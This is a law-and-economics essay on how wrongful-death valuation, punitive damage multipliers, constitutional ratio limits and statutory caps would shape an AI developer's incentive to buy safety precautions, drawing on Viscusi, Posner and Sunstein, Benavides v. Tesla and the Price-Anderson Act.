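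Viscusi imagines a product with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing its buyer. If damages for a death are $5 million, they add $500 to the price. Few customers would choose to pay that much extra so that their survivors could receive $5 million, and most people who buy life insurance buy far less. Damages of $14 million would add $1,400, compared with $150 for damages of $1.5 million. Because customers pay for damages through higher prices, Viscusi rejects the VSL as a routine measure of compensation. In *Identifying the Legitimate Role of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi (2019) keeps that position but accepts total damages equal to the VSL where the aim is to deter, as with punitive damages.

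The argument is strongest when the victims are customers, such as the users of a chatbot. They pay for the extra insurance, and the market may already protect them somewhat, since people pay less for a product they know is dangerous. Viscusi says that damages equal to the VSL would give the right incentive if nothing else were pushing the company towards safety. If reputation or regulation is already doing so, the same damages could make the company spend too much on safety.

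The objection that potential victims pay for damages based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) through higher prices is much weaker when an AI system kills strangers. Someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer. The damages instead raise prices for the developer's customers, who then pay something closer to the full cost of what they use. The victim also had no chance to demand a discount for the danger. Most of the AI catastrophes that people worry about would kill mainly strangers, so the case for VSL-based damages is stronger there than in an ordinary product liability suit.

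In principle, a legislature could separate what the developer pays from what the family receives. The developer might pay $14 million, with $1.5 million going to the survivors and the rest to the state. But the family and the developer would both gain by settling privately for, say, $5 million and leaving the state with nothing. To prevent this, the state would have to supervise settlements or collect its share in a separate proceeding.

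### Posner and Sunstein's proposal

Posner and Sunstein accept that compensation and deterrence are different aims, but they think tort law should serve both rather than leave deterrence to regulators. In their view, something is "seriously amiss" if damages for wrongful death give people far too little reason to avoid killing others. They want courts to award damages for the dead person's own loss as well as the survivors' losses, and they estimate that this would at least double average damages.

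Doubling the mean county court award of $3.8 million would raise the precaution's annual value to a strictly liable developer from $19 million to $38 million. If q is one in four, that value would rise from $4.8 million to $9.5 million, slightly less than the precaution costs. Hedonic damages alone might therefore be too small to change the developer's decision when many harms go uncompensated.

Posner and Sunstein want courts' awards to reflect individual circumstances more than regulators' figures do, even though a uniform VSL is cheaper to apply and harder for interest groups to manipulate. With a "hedometer" that measured the wellbeing each person lost, courts could compensate and deter accurately in every case, but no such device exists. In a disaster that struck people at random, the differences between individual awards would average out. Posner and Sunstein would also have regulators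 learn from the courts by counting grief and the loss of support to dependents.

Viscusi could agree with Posner and Sunstein about how much a developer should expect to pay and still disagree about compensatory damages. Posner and Sunstein would include the victim's own loss in those damages, while Viscusi would keep them close to the amount of insurance people want and rely on the negligence standard and occasional punitive damages to deter. Viscusi's approach works only if courts can identify negligence or are willing to award punitive damages. Neither seems reliable for AI, where developers hold most of the evidence and some of the risk would remain even with reasonable care.

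### Pressman's alternative

Some scholars who want hedonic damages reject the VSL as a way of measuring them. Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, argues that the VSL wrongly uses the victim's wealth to convert lost happiness into money, so the same loss is valued at less when the victim is poor. Pressman would use the wrongdoer's wealth instead, so that the wrongdoer faces a loss of wellbeing as large as the one it might cause.

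Suppose an extra dollar brings a victim ten times as much wellbeing as it brings the wrongdoer, and the victim's VSL is $2 million. Paying $2 million would reduce the wrongdoer's wellbeing by only a tenth of what the victim lost. Pressman's approach would set damages at roughly $20 million, ignoring that each dollar lost hurts more as the wrongdoer gets poorer. It would also remove any saving from endangering poor people instead of rich ones.

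The approach is hard to apply to a company, which has no wellbeing of its own. A court could look at the shareholders, but a large developer may have millions of them, including pension funds whose members are not rich. Economists would also object that poor people might prefer cash to so much safety. If a safety measure costs $20 million per life saved and the people it protects would pay only $2 million, they would be better off sharing $5 million and going without the measure. That objection is good when someone actually pays them the $5 million, but strangers exposed to a risk from AI usually receive nothing, so Pressman's argument is more persuasive for them.

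### Expert evidence on hedonic damages

Plaintiffs' lawyers began bringing the VSL into court in the 1980s. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1985), a federal court in Illinois let the economist Stan Smith testify about the value of life in a case over a police shooting, although the Seventh Circuit later ordered a new trial for other reasons. In *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1992), the Seventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of Smith's evidence. It doubted that spending on things like smoke detectors shows how much people value their lives, since advertising and safety rules also affect that spending. In *Smith v. Ingersoll-Rand* (2000), the Tenth Circuit approved a compromise in which an expert explained hedonic damages but gave the jury no figure. Viscusi noted that year that such damages had never become widespread.

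Some of the resistance is well founded. Frankel and Linke distinguish the value a group places on preventing one expected death from the value a person places on their own life. A regulator deciding how much to spend on safety needs the group's figure, but a court measuring a particular victim's loss needs the value that victim placed on their own life.

Experts have also used the figures in ways that the studies can't support. In injury cases, some have asked plaintiffs to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10. If a plaintiff's rating fell from 9 to 4.5, the expert would claim half of a $5 million VSL. Viscusi points out that the scale has nothing to do with risks of death, and that plaintiffs have an obvious reason to exaggerate the fall. Other experts subtract lost earnings from the VSL and call the remainder the lost enjoyment of life, which wrongly treats the VSL as a sum someone would accept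 in exchange for dying. Even a figure that the defence successfully disputes can help the plaintiff, because it leads jurors to consider awards in the millions.

These are good reasons for a court to reject the VSL as a measure of what a particular victim lost, but they matter much less if the court wants to give companies the right incentive. A developer deciding on a precaution chooses how much risk to impose on many unidentified people, and the VSL measures what such people would pay to reduce that risk.

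### Small risks, incomes and extinction

In the running example, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, spread evenly over the American population, is a risk of about 1 in 34 million per person per year. At $14 million per death, the precaution that halves this risk is worth about 20 cents a year to each American, or $70 million in total. The wage studies measure risks hundreds or thousands of times larger, so using the VSL even here requires some extrapolation, though everyone could afford the 20 cents.

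The calculation does not work for large risks. At the usual rate, someone facing a 50% chance of death would have to pay $7 million to remove it, which few people could afford. If a company instead had to pay people to accept the risk, they would demand far more than $7 million, and many would refuse any sum as death became certain. The VSL therefore means little for an AI system that exposes everyone to a large risk of death.

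The VSL also depends on income. Kearsley assumes that the two rise in proportion, so a 10% rise in real income raises the VSL by 10%. If courts applied that rule across countries, a death in a country where incomes are a tenth of American incomes would be valued at $1.4 million, slightly less than the lost-earnings figure in the running example. Within the United States, agencies avoid such differences by using the same value for rich and poor, a moral and political choice that doesn't follow from the wage data.

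Multiplying $14 million by the world's 8 billion people gives about $110 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. That sum does not measure what humanity would pay to avoid extinction, since nobody could pay it, and it applies an American value to everyone. It also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, because the VSL adds up only what living people would pay for their own safety. How much future lives should count is an ethical question that wage studies can't answer.

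## Punitive damages and the multiplier for harms that go unpaid

A developer that pays $14 million for a death still has too little reason to be careful if it pays for only one death in four. Punitive damages can make up the difference. Courts mostly treat them as punishment, but Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

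### The 1/q rule

In the model of care, the developer has the right incentive when its expected payment for each harm, q·D, equals the harm h. Total damages should therefore be

D = h/q.

If compensation covers the whole harm, punitive damages should add

h/q − h = h · (1 − q)/q.

A developer that pays for only one in four of the harms it causes should therefore owe four times the harm each time it pays, made up of compensation and punitive damages three times as large. If it pays for every harm, punitive damages should normally be zero, however badly it behaved.

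In the running example, where q is one in four, the rule raises damages based on lost earnings from $1.5 million to $6 million per death. The precaution that prevents five expected deaths a year then saves the developer $7.5 million a year, the same as if the developer always paid $1.5 million per death. That is still less than the precaution's $10 million cost, because the multiplier corrects for unpaid harms but not for a low value per death. If the court starts from $14 million per death instead, damages rise to $56 million per death and the precaution saves $70 million a year.

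A jury estimating q, the chance that the company would be caught, may put it at 100% because the claimant has already caught the company by the time of the trial. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that the relevant chance is the one the company faced when it chose its conduct. His example is a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars that caused at least 13 deaths. Regulators then valued a life at $9.1 million, which puts the harm from 13 deaths at $118 million. If the chance of tracing the deaths to the switch was one in ten, the right penalty was $1.18 billion. The government fined the company $35 million, the legal maximum.

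### Why harms from AI may go unpaid

Victims can't sue a developer if they don't know that its system was involved, as with the stolen bank login described earlier. Those who do know may face several possible defendants. In an AI-assisted attack, these could include the attacker, the developer of the model, the firm that built an app on it and the organisation whose weak security let the attacker in. The developer can argue that the attacker would have done the same harm with another company's model. Where courts divide damages by fault, a developer that loses may still pay for only a small part of the harm, which weakens its incentive to invest in safety in the same way as a low q.

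Companies can also hide what went wrong. In the lawsuit over the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, Tesla denied having certain crash data. An outside expert recovered it, and the judge sanctioned the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. General Motors kept its ignition defect from regulators for at least seven years and settled some claims confidentially. Viscusi suggests accounting for such secrecy when estimating q, so that hiding a defect raises the eventual penalty. Otherwise, larger awards give companies more reason to hide defects.

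Nobody seems to have measured q for AI, and it probably varies a lot between harms. An incident that killed 1,000 people would attract many investigators and lawyers, so the one in four used in the running example may be too low. Thousands of small frauds might not lead to any lawsuits. A court that used one average multiplier for both would charge too much for the disaster and too little for the frauds.

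### The misconduct requirement

American courts are supposed to award punitive damages for outrageous behaviour, and negligence alone is not enough, as Diamond (1997) notes in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages*. Nor do courts award them just because a harm was likely to go unpaid. Florida requires "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla (2025) quotes the state's definitions in a motion against the Benavides verdict. Intentional misconduct means going ahead with actual knowledge that the conduct is wrong and that injury is highly probable. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for the life or safety of others.

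Limiting punitive damages to conduct that is at least reckless makes sense if the purpose is to punish, since it seems unfair to punish a company for harms that were merely hard to trace. But the limit fits poorly with the 1/q rule. A strictly liable developer that took reasonable care pays no punitive damages, and neither does a negligent one that was not reckless, so nothing makes up for the harms they cause but don't pay for.

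The requirement also raises the multiplier needed in the cases that do qualify. Let s be the share of paid cases in which a court adds punitive damages P. The developer expects to pay q·(h + s·P) for each harm, and this equals h only if

P = h · (1 − q)/(q·s).

If developers pay for only one in four of the harms they cause, punitive damages of three times the harm, awarded in every paid case on top of compensation, make their expected payments equal the harm. If courts award punitive damages in only one in ten paid cases, each award has to be 30 times the harm. Calandrillo (2012) proposes dropping the misconduct test and awarding punitive damages whenever defendants could have escaped liability, even if they did nothing egregious.

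### The Supreme Court's limits on the ratio

The Supreme Court has used the constitutional guarantee of due process to limit punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer learned that BMW had repainted his supposedly new car without telling him. He won $4,000 in compensation and, after a state court reduced the jury's award, $2 million in punitive damages. The Court found the punitive award grossly excessive and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive damages compare with the harm, and what civil penalties apply to similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Many courts treat nine to one as the practical ceiling.

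In *State Farm*, the Court also suggested that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages should perhaps not exceed it. The Court imposed a one-to-one limit in *Exxon v. Baker* (2008), a case over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million. It was applying federal maritime law, so the decision does not bind state courts in ordinary injury cases, but it is a useful precedent for defendants.

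The table shows how much of the harm a developer expects to pay for if courts follow the 1/q rule up to each limit. It assumes that compensation covers the whole harm and that courts add punitive damages in every paid case.

| Chance of paying (q) | Multiplier needed | Share of harm paid without punitive damages | Share paid with a one-to-one limit | Share paid with a nine-to-one limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
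| 1 in 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

If punitive damages are capped at nine times compensatory damages, total damages can be at most ten times the harm. That is too little to make up for unpaid harms when q, the chance that the developer pays for a harm it causes, is below one in ten. Because punitive damages also require misconduct, total damages can fall short even when q is higher. For example, if q is one in four and only one paid case in ten leads to punitive damages, the developer expects to pay for less than half of the harm, even with punitive damages at the nine-to-one limit.

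The Supreme Court accepted in *Gore* that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. In *State Farm*, Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, but the Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and the 1/q rule comes close to doing that. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, concludes that the Court has "all but rejected economic deterrence" in favour of retribution, although states keep some freedom to adopt deterrence as their own goal. Calandrillo says a ceiling of ten times compensation makes "zero sense" economically.

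### How the ratio depends on the value of a death

A limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages makes the valuation method matter more, because each dollar of compensation raises the maximum punitive award. In *Diaz v. Tesla*, a case about racial harassment at a Tesla factory, a jury awarded $6.9 million for emotional distress and $130 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the compensation to $1.5 million and the punitive damages to nine times that, or $13.5 million, according to the law firm Proskauer (2022). At the same ratio, the original compensation would have allowed $62 million in punitive damages, so cutting compensation by $5.4 million lowered the maximum by almost $49 million. Diaz refused the reduced award, and a second jury awarded far less, though its punitive damages were still more than 17 times compensation (Proskauer, 2023).

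In the running example, lost earnings for 1,000 deaths come to $1.5 billion, and punitive damages at nine to one bring the total to $15 billion. Valuing each death at $14 million would give a total close to that, $14 billion, without any multiplier. Correcting the low value per death therefore uses up almost the whole permitted multiplier and leaves little to make up for harms that go unpaid. If $14 million is the right value and compensation covers only lost earnings, a nine-to-one limit keeps total damages too low whenever q is below about 93%.

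*Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages* (Hersch and Viscusi, 2010) proposes that when a death case warrants punitive damages, the court should leave compensation unchanged and add enough to bring the total up to the value of a statistical life (VSL). Viscusi later divides this total by the chance of detection, so a company would owe twice the VSL if the chance was 50% and ten times the VSL if it was 10%. Hersch and Viscusi consider the Supreme Court's attention to the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages misplaced, since the company's incentive depends on the total. They also want different criteria for injuries and for property damage, where compensation already equals the loss.

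Under their method, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages depends heavily on who dies. For the 40-year-old earner in the earlier table, lost-earnings damages are $1.09 million, so a total of $14 million implies punitive damages about 12 times compensation. For the 75-year-old, damages are $104,000 and the ratio is about 134 to one. A nine-to-one limit would hold the totals to $10.9 million and $1.04 million. Punitive damages, like compensation, would then be lower for people who earn less.

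The next table shows what the $10 million precaution saves the developer each year when q is one in four, again assuming punitive damages in every paid case.

| Damages | Total per death | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings only | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Lost earnings, punitive damages at one to one | $3 million | $3.8 million |
| Lost earnings with the 1/q rule | $6 million | $7.5 million |
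| VSL, no multiplier | $14 million | $17.5 million |
| Lost earnings, punitive damages at nine to one | $15 million | $18.8 million |
| Hersch and Viscusi's total, divided by q | $56 million | $70 million |

The developer would buy the precaution if punitive damages were nine times compensation, but not if they only equaled it. Compensation of $1.5 billion is clearly substantial, so a court could realistically apply the lower ratio. Hersch and Viscusi's method would require punitive damages of $54.5 million per death, or 36 times compensation, which courts would be very unlikely to uphold under current case law.

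### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The jury in the Tesla case valued the harm to Benavides and Dillon Angulo at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the two were also to split $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). The driver, George McGee, had already settled. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Electrek, 2026).

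In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to throw out the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Business and insurance groups also supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). After filing the brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

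Much of the dispute concerns which compensation figure to compare with the punitive damages. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensation. Bloom used the full $129 million, which makes the ratio about 1.6 to one. The Chamber uses Tesla's share of $42.6 million, which makes it almost five to one, and argues that the Constitution may allow no more than one to one. It objects that under Bloom's method, a defendant with 1% of the fault for a $1 million harm could owe $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times its share of the compensation.

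| Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Total compared with the full harm | Value of q at which the 1/q rule gives this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (the verdict) | $242.6 million | 188% | 53% |
| $127.7 million (three times Tesla's share) | $170.3 million | 132% | 76% |
| $42.6 million (equal to Tesla's share) | $85.1 million | 66% | none |
| None | $42.6 million | 33% | none |

A safety feature that would have prevented the crash would have prevented all $129 million of the harm. With a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, Tesla would pay less than that even in this case, which it lost. The verdict's total is right if Tesla pays for roughly half of such harms, an assumption that doesn't seem extreme given the missing crash data. There is no sign that the jury reasoned this way.

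The verdict is harder to justify using the VSL. If Tesla's third of the compensation for Benavides's death was $19.5 million, the jury valued the whole loss at about $59 million, four times the Department of Transportation's current VSL. Hersch and Viscusi's method would justify punitive damages for the death only if q was below about 73%. If half of the $200 million in punitive damages was for the death, Tesla's total for the death would match their method only if q was about 12%.

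Tesla also argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages entirely. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let another driver's family seek them, because Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom had earlier distinguished that case, saying that the Benavides record contained evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. If following industry practice is a complete defence, AI developers could avoid punitive damages even when safety practices are weak across the whole industry.

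### Do punitive damages deter?

In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), Viscusi argued for abolishing punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not generally allow them, so he compared those states with the rest. Between 1988 and 1992, the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with about 13.5 elsewhere. In both groups, 36% of facilities reduced their toxic discharges. He also found no significant deterrent effect after adjusting for differences such as income and industry mix. He concluded that punitive damages were too unpredictable to influence safety decisions, and that regulation, markets and compensation already provided enough incentive. A grant from Exxon paid for part of the research.

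The philosopher David Luban objected that companies may follow the same safety practices everywhere, so that people in Michigan benefit from punitive damages in other states. In *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998), Viscusi answered that he had left out nationally marketed products such as cars for this reason, and that differences between states' workers' compensation systems do affect job safety. That answer is fair for chemical spills but doesn't help much with AI, because a developer usually offers the same model across the country.

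Luban also defended punitive damages as a bounty that encourages lawyers to bring cases. If the bounty works, it raises q and reduces the multiplier that courts need. Viscusi replied that cases with punitive damages already tend to involve large compensation, while small claims are the ones that lack lawyers. His point seems right for the small frauds that AI makes easier.

The argument that punitive damages are unpredictable is weaker. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues studied almost 3,000 trials and found that punitive damages tend to rise with compensation. Luban summarised the relationship as 8.117 × compensation^0.782, which gives about $550,000 for compensation of $1.5 million. Viscusi objected that the study explains only 12% of the variation in whether a court awards punitive damages, and that companies don't know the compensation in advance either. But a risk-neutral developer doesn't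 need to predict individual awards. Even if juries chose at random which accidents to punish, a company that halved its accidents would halve its expected punitive damages. Random punishment would, however, give the company no extra reason to avoid the reckless conduct that the law means to punish.

### Companies that put a price on lives

General Motors' analysis of fuel fires helped bring about the $4.8 billion punitive verdict in the Malibu case. It valued each death at $200,000, similar to court awards at the time, which made preventing the fires worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59, more than the analysis could justify. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million, Viscusi calculates, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car, well above that cost. Ford had used the same $200,000 figure in a study of rollovers.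 Plaintiffs cited that study in a case over a burning Ford Pinto, even though the car had been hit from behind. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $3.5 million.

Both companies had valued deaths at roughly what courts would make them pay. The juries' reaction suggests that a developer is unwise to plan safety assuming it will pay only for lost earnings.

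Using a higher value may not protect a company, though. In the mock-jury experiments mentioned earlier, Viscusi described a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a better electrical system, or $4 million per life. In the scenario, courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The first study's 489 participants received standard instructions on punitive damages and read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. A follow-up study with 206 new participants tested two more accounts.

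| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, as courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as regulators did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that such analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

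With each life valued at $3 million, the precaution cost more than it was worth, so the company was not negligent under the Hand formula, let alone reckless. Most participants still wanted to punish it, and the median award was ten times the median against a company that had done no analysis.

The participants answered questions about a short scenario individually, without lawyers, witnesses or jury deliberation. In *Exxon v. Baker*, the Supreme Court declined to rely on similar mock-jury studies, including a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon had paid for part of the research.

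If real juries behave like this, a developer has a reason not to write down risk estimates. A memo in which the developer puts the chance of a mass-casualty incident at 1% a year and rejects a $10 million precaution would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs, especially where punitive damages require proof that the company knew of the danger. Viscusi thinks American carmakers learned not to write such analyses down. Company risk analyses featured prominently in five of the ten punitive verdicts above $100 million against carmakers in injury cases. Decades later, General Motors' 315-page report on the ignition switch mentioned no safety studies of the part, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect".

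The carmakers' history is not conclusive, because General Motors may have stayed silent to avoid an expensive recall rather than out of fear of punitive damages. Doing no analysis also gave the company little protection in the experiment, where 85% of participants would have punished it anyway. A developer that doesn't estimate its risks will probably miss inexpensive precautions and be liable for more accidents. A regulator could also require written risk assessments.

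Viscusi proposes a safe harbour so that companies don't avoid such analyses. If a company followed the government's methods and used its VSL, it could show the jury an analysis in which a safety feature had failed the cost-benefit test, but the plaintiff could not introduce that analysis separately. The safe harbour would not protect the analysis if the feature had passed and the company left it out anyway.

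This safe harbour would work better for cars than for advanced AI, because carmakers have crash statistics, while a developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe has to rely heavily on judgment. In the running example, the precaution is worth $70 million a year if the initial risk is 1%. If the developer puts the risk at 0.1% instead, the precaution is worth $7 million and fails the test, and the analysis falls within the safe harbour. An outside reviewer would need to check the probability as well as the value placed on each life.

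### Insurance against punitive damages

States disagree about whether companies may insure against punitive damages. When Viscusi compared the states in 1998, some allowed it, some prohibited it, and some had not settled the question. States that prohibited it had about twice the population of those that allowed it.

If insurers charged each company according to its risk, insurance would preserve the incentive to take care, because careless developers would pay higher premiums. If insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, everyone pays a similar premium and the incentive largely disappears. In the 1998 figures, states that allowed insurance had about 16.7 chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with 10.8 in states that prohibited it. Weaker deterrence could explain the difference, but the states that allowed insurance may just have had more chemical plants, and Viscusi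 did not read the figures as evidence that insurability affects safety. Insurers have much less experience with AI catastrophes than with chemical spills, so for now their premiums are unlikely to track a developer's precautions closely.

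## Caps on damages

A high value per death or a large multiplier does little to improve safety if a statute caps the award. American law has three main kinds of damage cap. Caps on non-economic damages limit awards for losses that have no market price, such as pain, grief and lost companionship, but not for medical bills or lost earnings. Tennessee limits these awards to $750,000 in most injury cases. Caps on punitive damages may be a fixed sum, such as $350,000 in Virginia, or a multiple of compensatory damages, such as three times in Florida. Caps on total liability limit everything the defendant owes. Indiana allows a patient at most $1.8 million for malpractice, and the federal Price-Anderson Act limits what the nuclear industry owes for one accident to about $16 billion.

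Indiana's cap applies to each patient, so a hospital that harms ten people can owe ten times as much as one that harms a single person. The Price-Anderson cap covers a whole accident, so once damages reach it, the nuclear industry owes nothing more for further deaths.

### How a cap changes the developer's choice

With a cap C on total liability for an incident, the developer's expected liability is

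p · q · min(D, C),

where min(D, C) is the damages or the cap, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a legislature sets the cap at $1 billion. The 1,000 deaths in the running example come to $1.5 billion at the illustrative lost-earnings figure and $14 billion at the illustrative value of a statistical life (VSL), so the developer owes $1 billion either way. The precaution halves the 1% yearly risk. If q is one in four, it saves the developer

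0.5% × 1/4 × $1 billion = $1.25 million a year,

compared with $1.9 million or $17.5 million without the cap. The choice of valuation method no longer matters, because any value above $1 million per death gives the same answer. At $14 million per death, the cap would have to be at least $8 billion before the developer would spend $10 million a year on the precaution.

A different precaution might leave the chance of an incident at 1% but halve the number of deaths, perhaps by detecting an attack in progress. It would also prevent five expected deaths a year. The table compares the two precautions when q is one in four.

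| Damages per death | Cap | Yearly saving from halving the probability | Yearly saving from halving the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | None | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| $1.5 million | $1 billion | $1.25 million | $0.6 million |
| $14 million | None | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| $14 million | $1 billion | $1.25 million | Nothing |

At $14 million per death, damages for 500 deaths come to $7 billion, still far above the cap. The developer therefore gains nothing by making the incident smaller, and preventing it altogether saves the developer only the capped amount.

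A cap on each incident also lowers a developer's expected liability when the same expected harm comes from rarer, larger incidents. A 10% yearly chance of 100 deaths and a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths both mean ten expected deaths a year. If each death costs $14 million, the cap is $1 billion per incident, and the developer always pays, the smaller incident costs it an average of $100 million a year and the larger one $10 million. A developer choosing between two designs with these risks would prefer the one with the rarer, deadlier failures.

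The cap does less harm under negligence if courts still count every death when deciding what reasonable care required. A developer that skips the precaution and always pays then expects to owe $10 million a year, the same as the cost of the precaution. If q is one in four, it expects to owe only $2.5 million, so skipping the precaution is cheaper.

Caps on punitive damages affect only the multiplier. When q is one in four, the 1/q rule requires punitive damages of three times compensation, which is the most Florida's limit allows. Virginia's limit would allow only $350,000 on top of each family's $1.5 million in compensation, even if every family sued separately. Under Virginia's limit, the precaution would save the developer $2.3 million a year, compared with $7.5 million under the full rule.

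### Children and retired people

A cap on non-economic damages sets the same limit for everyone, but its effect depends on how much of an award consists of lost earnings. Suppose a jury would give each family $2 million for grief and lost companionship, and a statute limits that part to $250,000. The table uses the three people from the lost-earnings calculation and assumes a 3% discount rate and a state that counts only the loss to dependents.

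| Person | Financial loss | Award without the cap | Award with the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old earner | $1.09 million | $3.09 million | $1.34 million | 57% |
| 15-year-old | None | $2 million | $250,000 | 88% |
| 75-year-old with a spouse | $104,000 | $2.1 million | $354,000 | 83% |

The award for the earner's death is about one and a half times the teenager's without the cap and more than five times with it. But in states where the estate can claim lost savings, the cap reduces the teenager's award by about 54%, a slightly smaller percentage than the earner's. Retired people have no such protection, whether or not the estate can claim lost savings.

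California, which has the longest experience with such a cap, limited non-economic damages for malpractice to $250,000 from 1975 until the end of 2022, with no adjustment for inflation. In *Capping Non-Economic Awards in Medical Malpractice Trials* (2004), Pace, Golinelli and Zakaras examined 257 verdicts for patients or their families there between 1995 and 1999. The cap reduced the award in 45% of these cases and cut defendants' total liability by 30%. It reduced awards more often when the patient had died (58% of cases) than when the patient survived (41%), as one would expect if grief makes up much of the award for a death. California has since raised the limit for deaths, which is $650,000 in 2026 and will reach $1 million in 2033.

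These caps can lower q as well as the award. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of what the client wins, and a third of $250,000 may not cover the cost of a technical case against an AI company. Some families with good claims will then be unable to find a lawyer. New York has no general cap of this kind, but it does not compensate grief in wrongful death claims, which has the same effect as a cap of zero.

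### Whether caps make people less safe

If damages deter carelessness, capping damages should make accidents more common. Zabinski and Black (2022) tested this for hospitals in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas all capped non-economic damages for malpractice between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black measured safety with a standard set of indicators of preventable harm, such as surgical instruments left inside patients and infections from catheters. They compared the change in those five states with the change over the same years in states that had not adopted caps.

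Safety gradually fell in the five states relative to the others, across many kinds of harm. The slow decline suggests that hospitals let safety programmes weaken over several years, because the effect would have been sudden if doctors had just become less careful when the law changed. The evidence is limited, since only five states were studied and all of them adopted caps while malpractice premiums were rising. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used similar measures of quality with a different set of hospital records and found no deterioration after caps.

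Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents in general. It compared accidental death rates across states from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor vehicle accidents. Caps on non-economic damages, stricter standards of proof for punitive damages and product liability reforms were all associated with fewer deaths. Deaths were higher with reforms that reduce damages when the victim has already received money from another source, such as insurance. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that the reforms together had prevented about 24,000 deaths. Their explanation is that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people buy more of them. People may also take more care if they expect less compensation.

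Both findings could be true, because Zabinski and Black counted harms inside hospitals and Rubin and Shepherd counted deaths in the whole population. A hypothetical medical device saves 50 lives a year and kills 10 people through defects. After a cap, its maker takes less care, and defects would kill 12 people if sales stayed the same. But the cap also lowers the price, and sales rise by 10%. The device now saves 55 people and kills about 13, for a net of about 42 lives saved instead of 40. Researchers who counted only deaths from defects would find that the cap made the device more dangerous, even though those who counted all deaths would find that it saved about two lives.

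I would not put much weight on the 24,000 figure.

Many accidental deaths, such as drownings and drug overdoses, rarely lead to lawsuits. States that limited damages may also have differed from other states in ways that affected accidental deaths.

The benefit that Rubin and Shepherd describe also depends on the product protecting the people who use it. An AI system that helps doctors diagnose cancer could provide that benefit, since cheaper access might save more patients than extra errors would kill. It is much harder to see how a cap would help the victims of an AI-assisted attack, who are no safer when the developer's prices fall. The hospital study is the better guide to harm to third parties, although neither study covered anything like a catastrophe.

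### The Price-Anderson Act

The best-known American cap on liability for catastrophes covers nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, while a government study that year estimated the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Act limited liability for an accident to $560 million and had the government pay $500 million of it. Congress later moved the government's share to the industry.

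Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the United States must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could reach almost $15.8 billion, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation, but victims have no right to it. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's liability cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), and in 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

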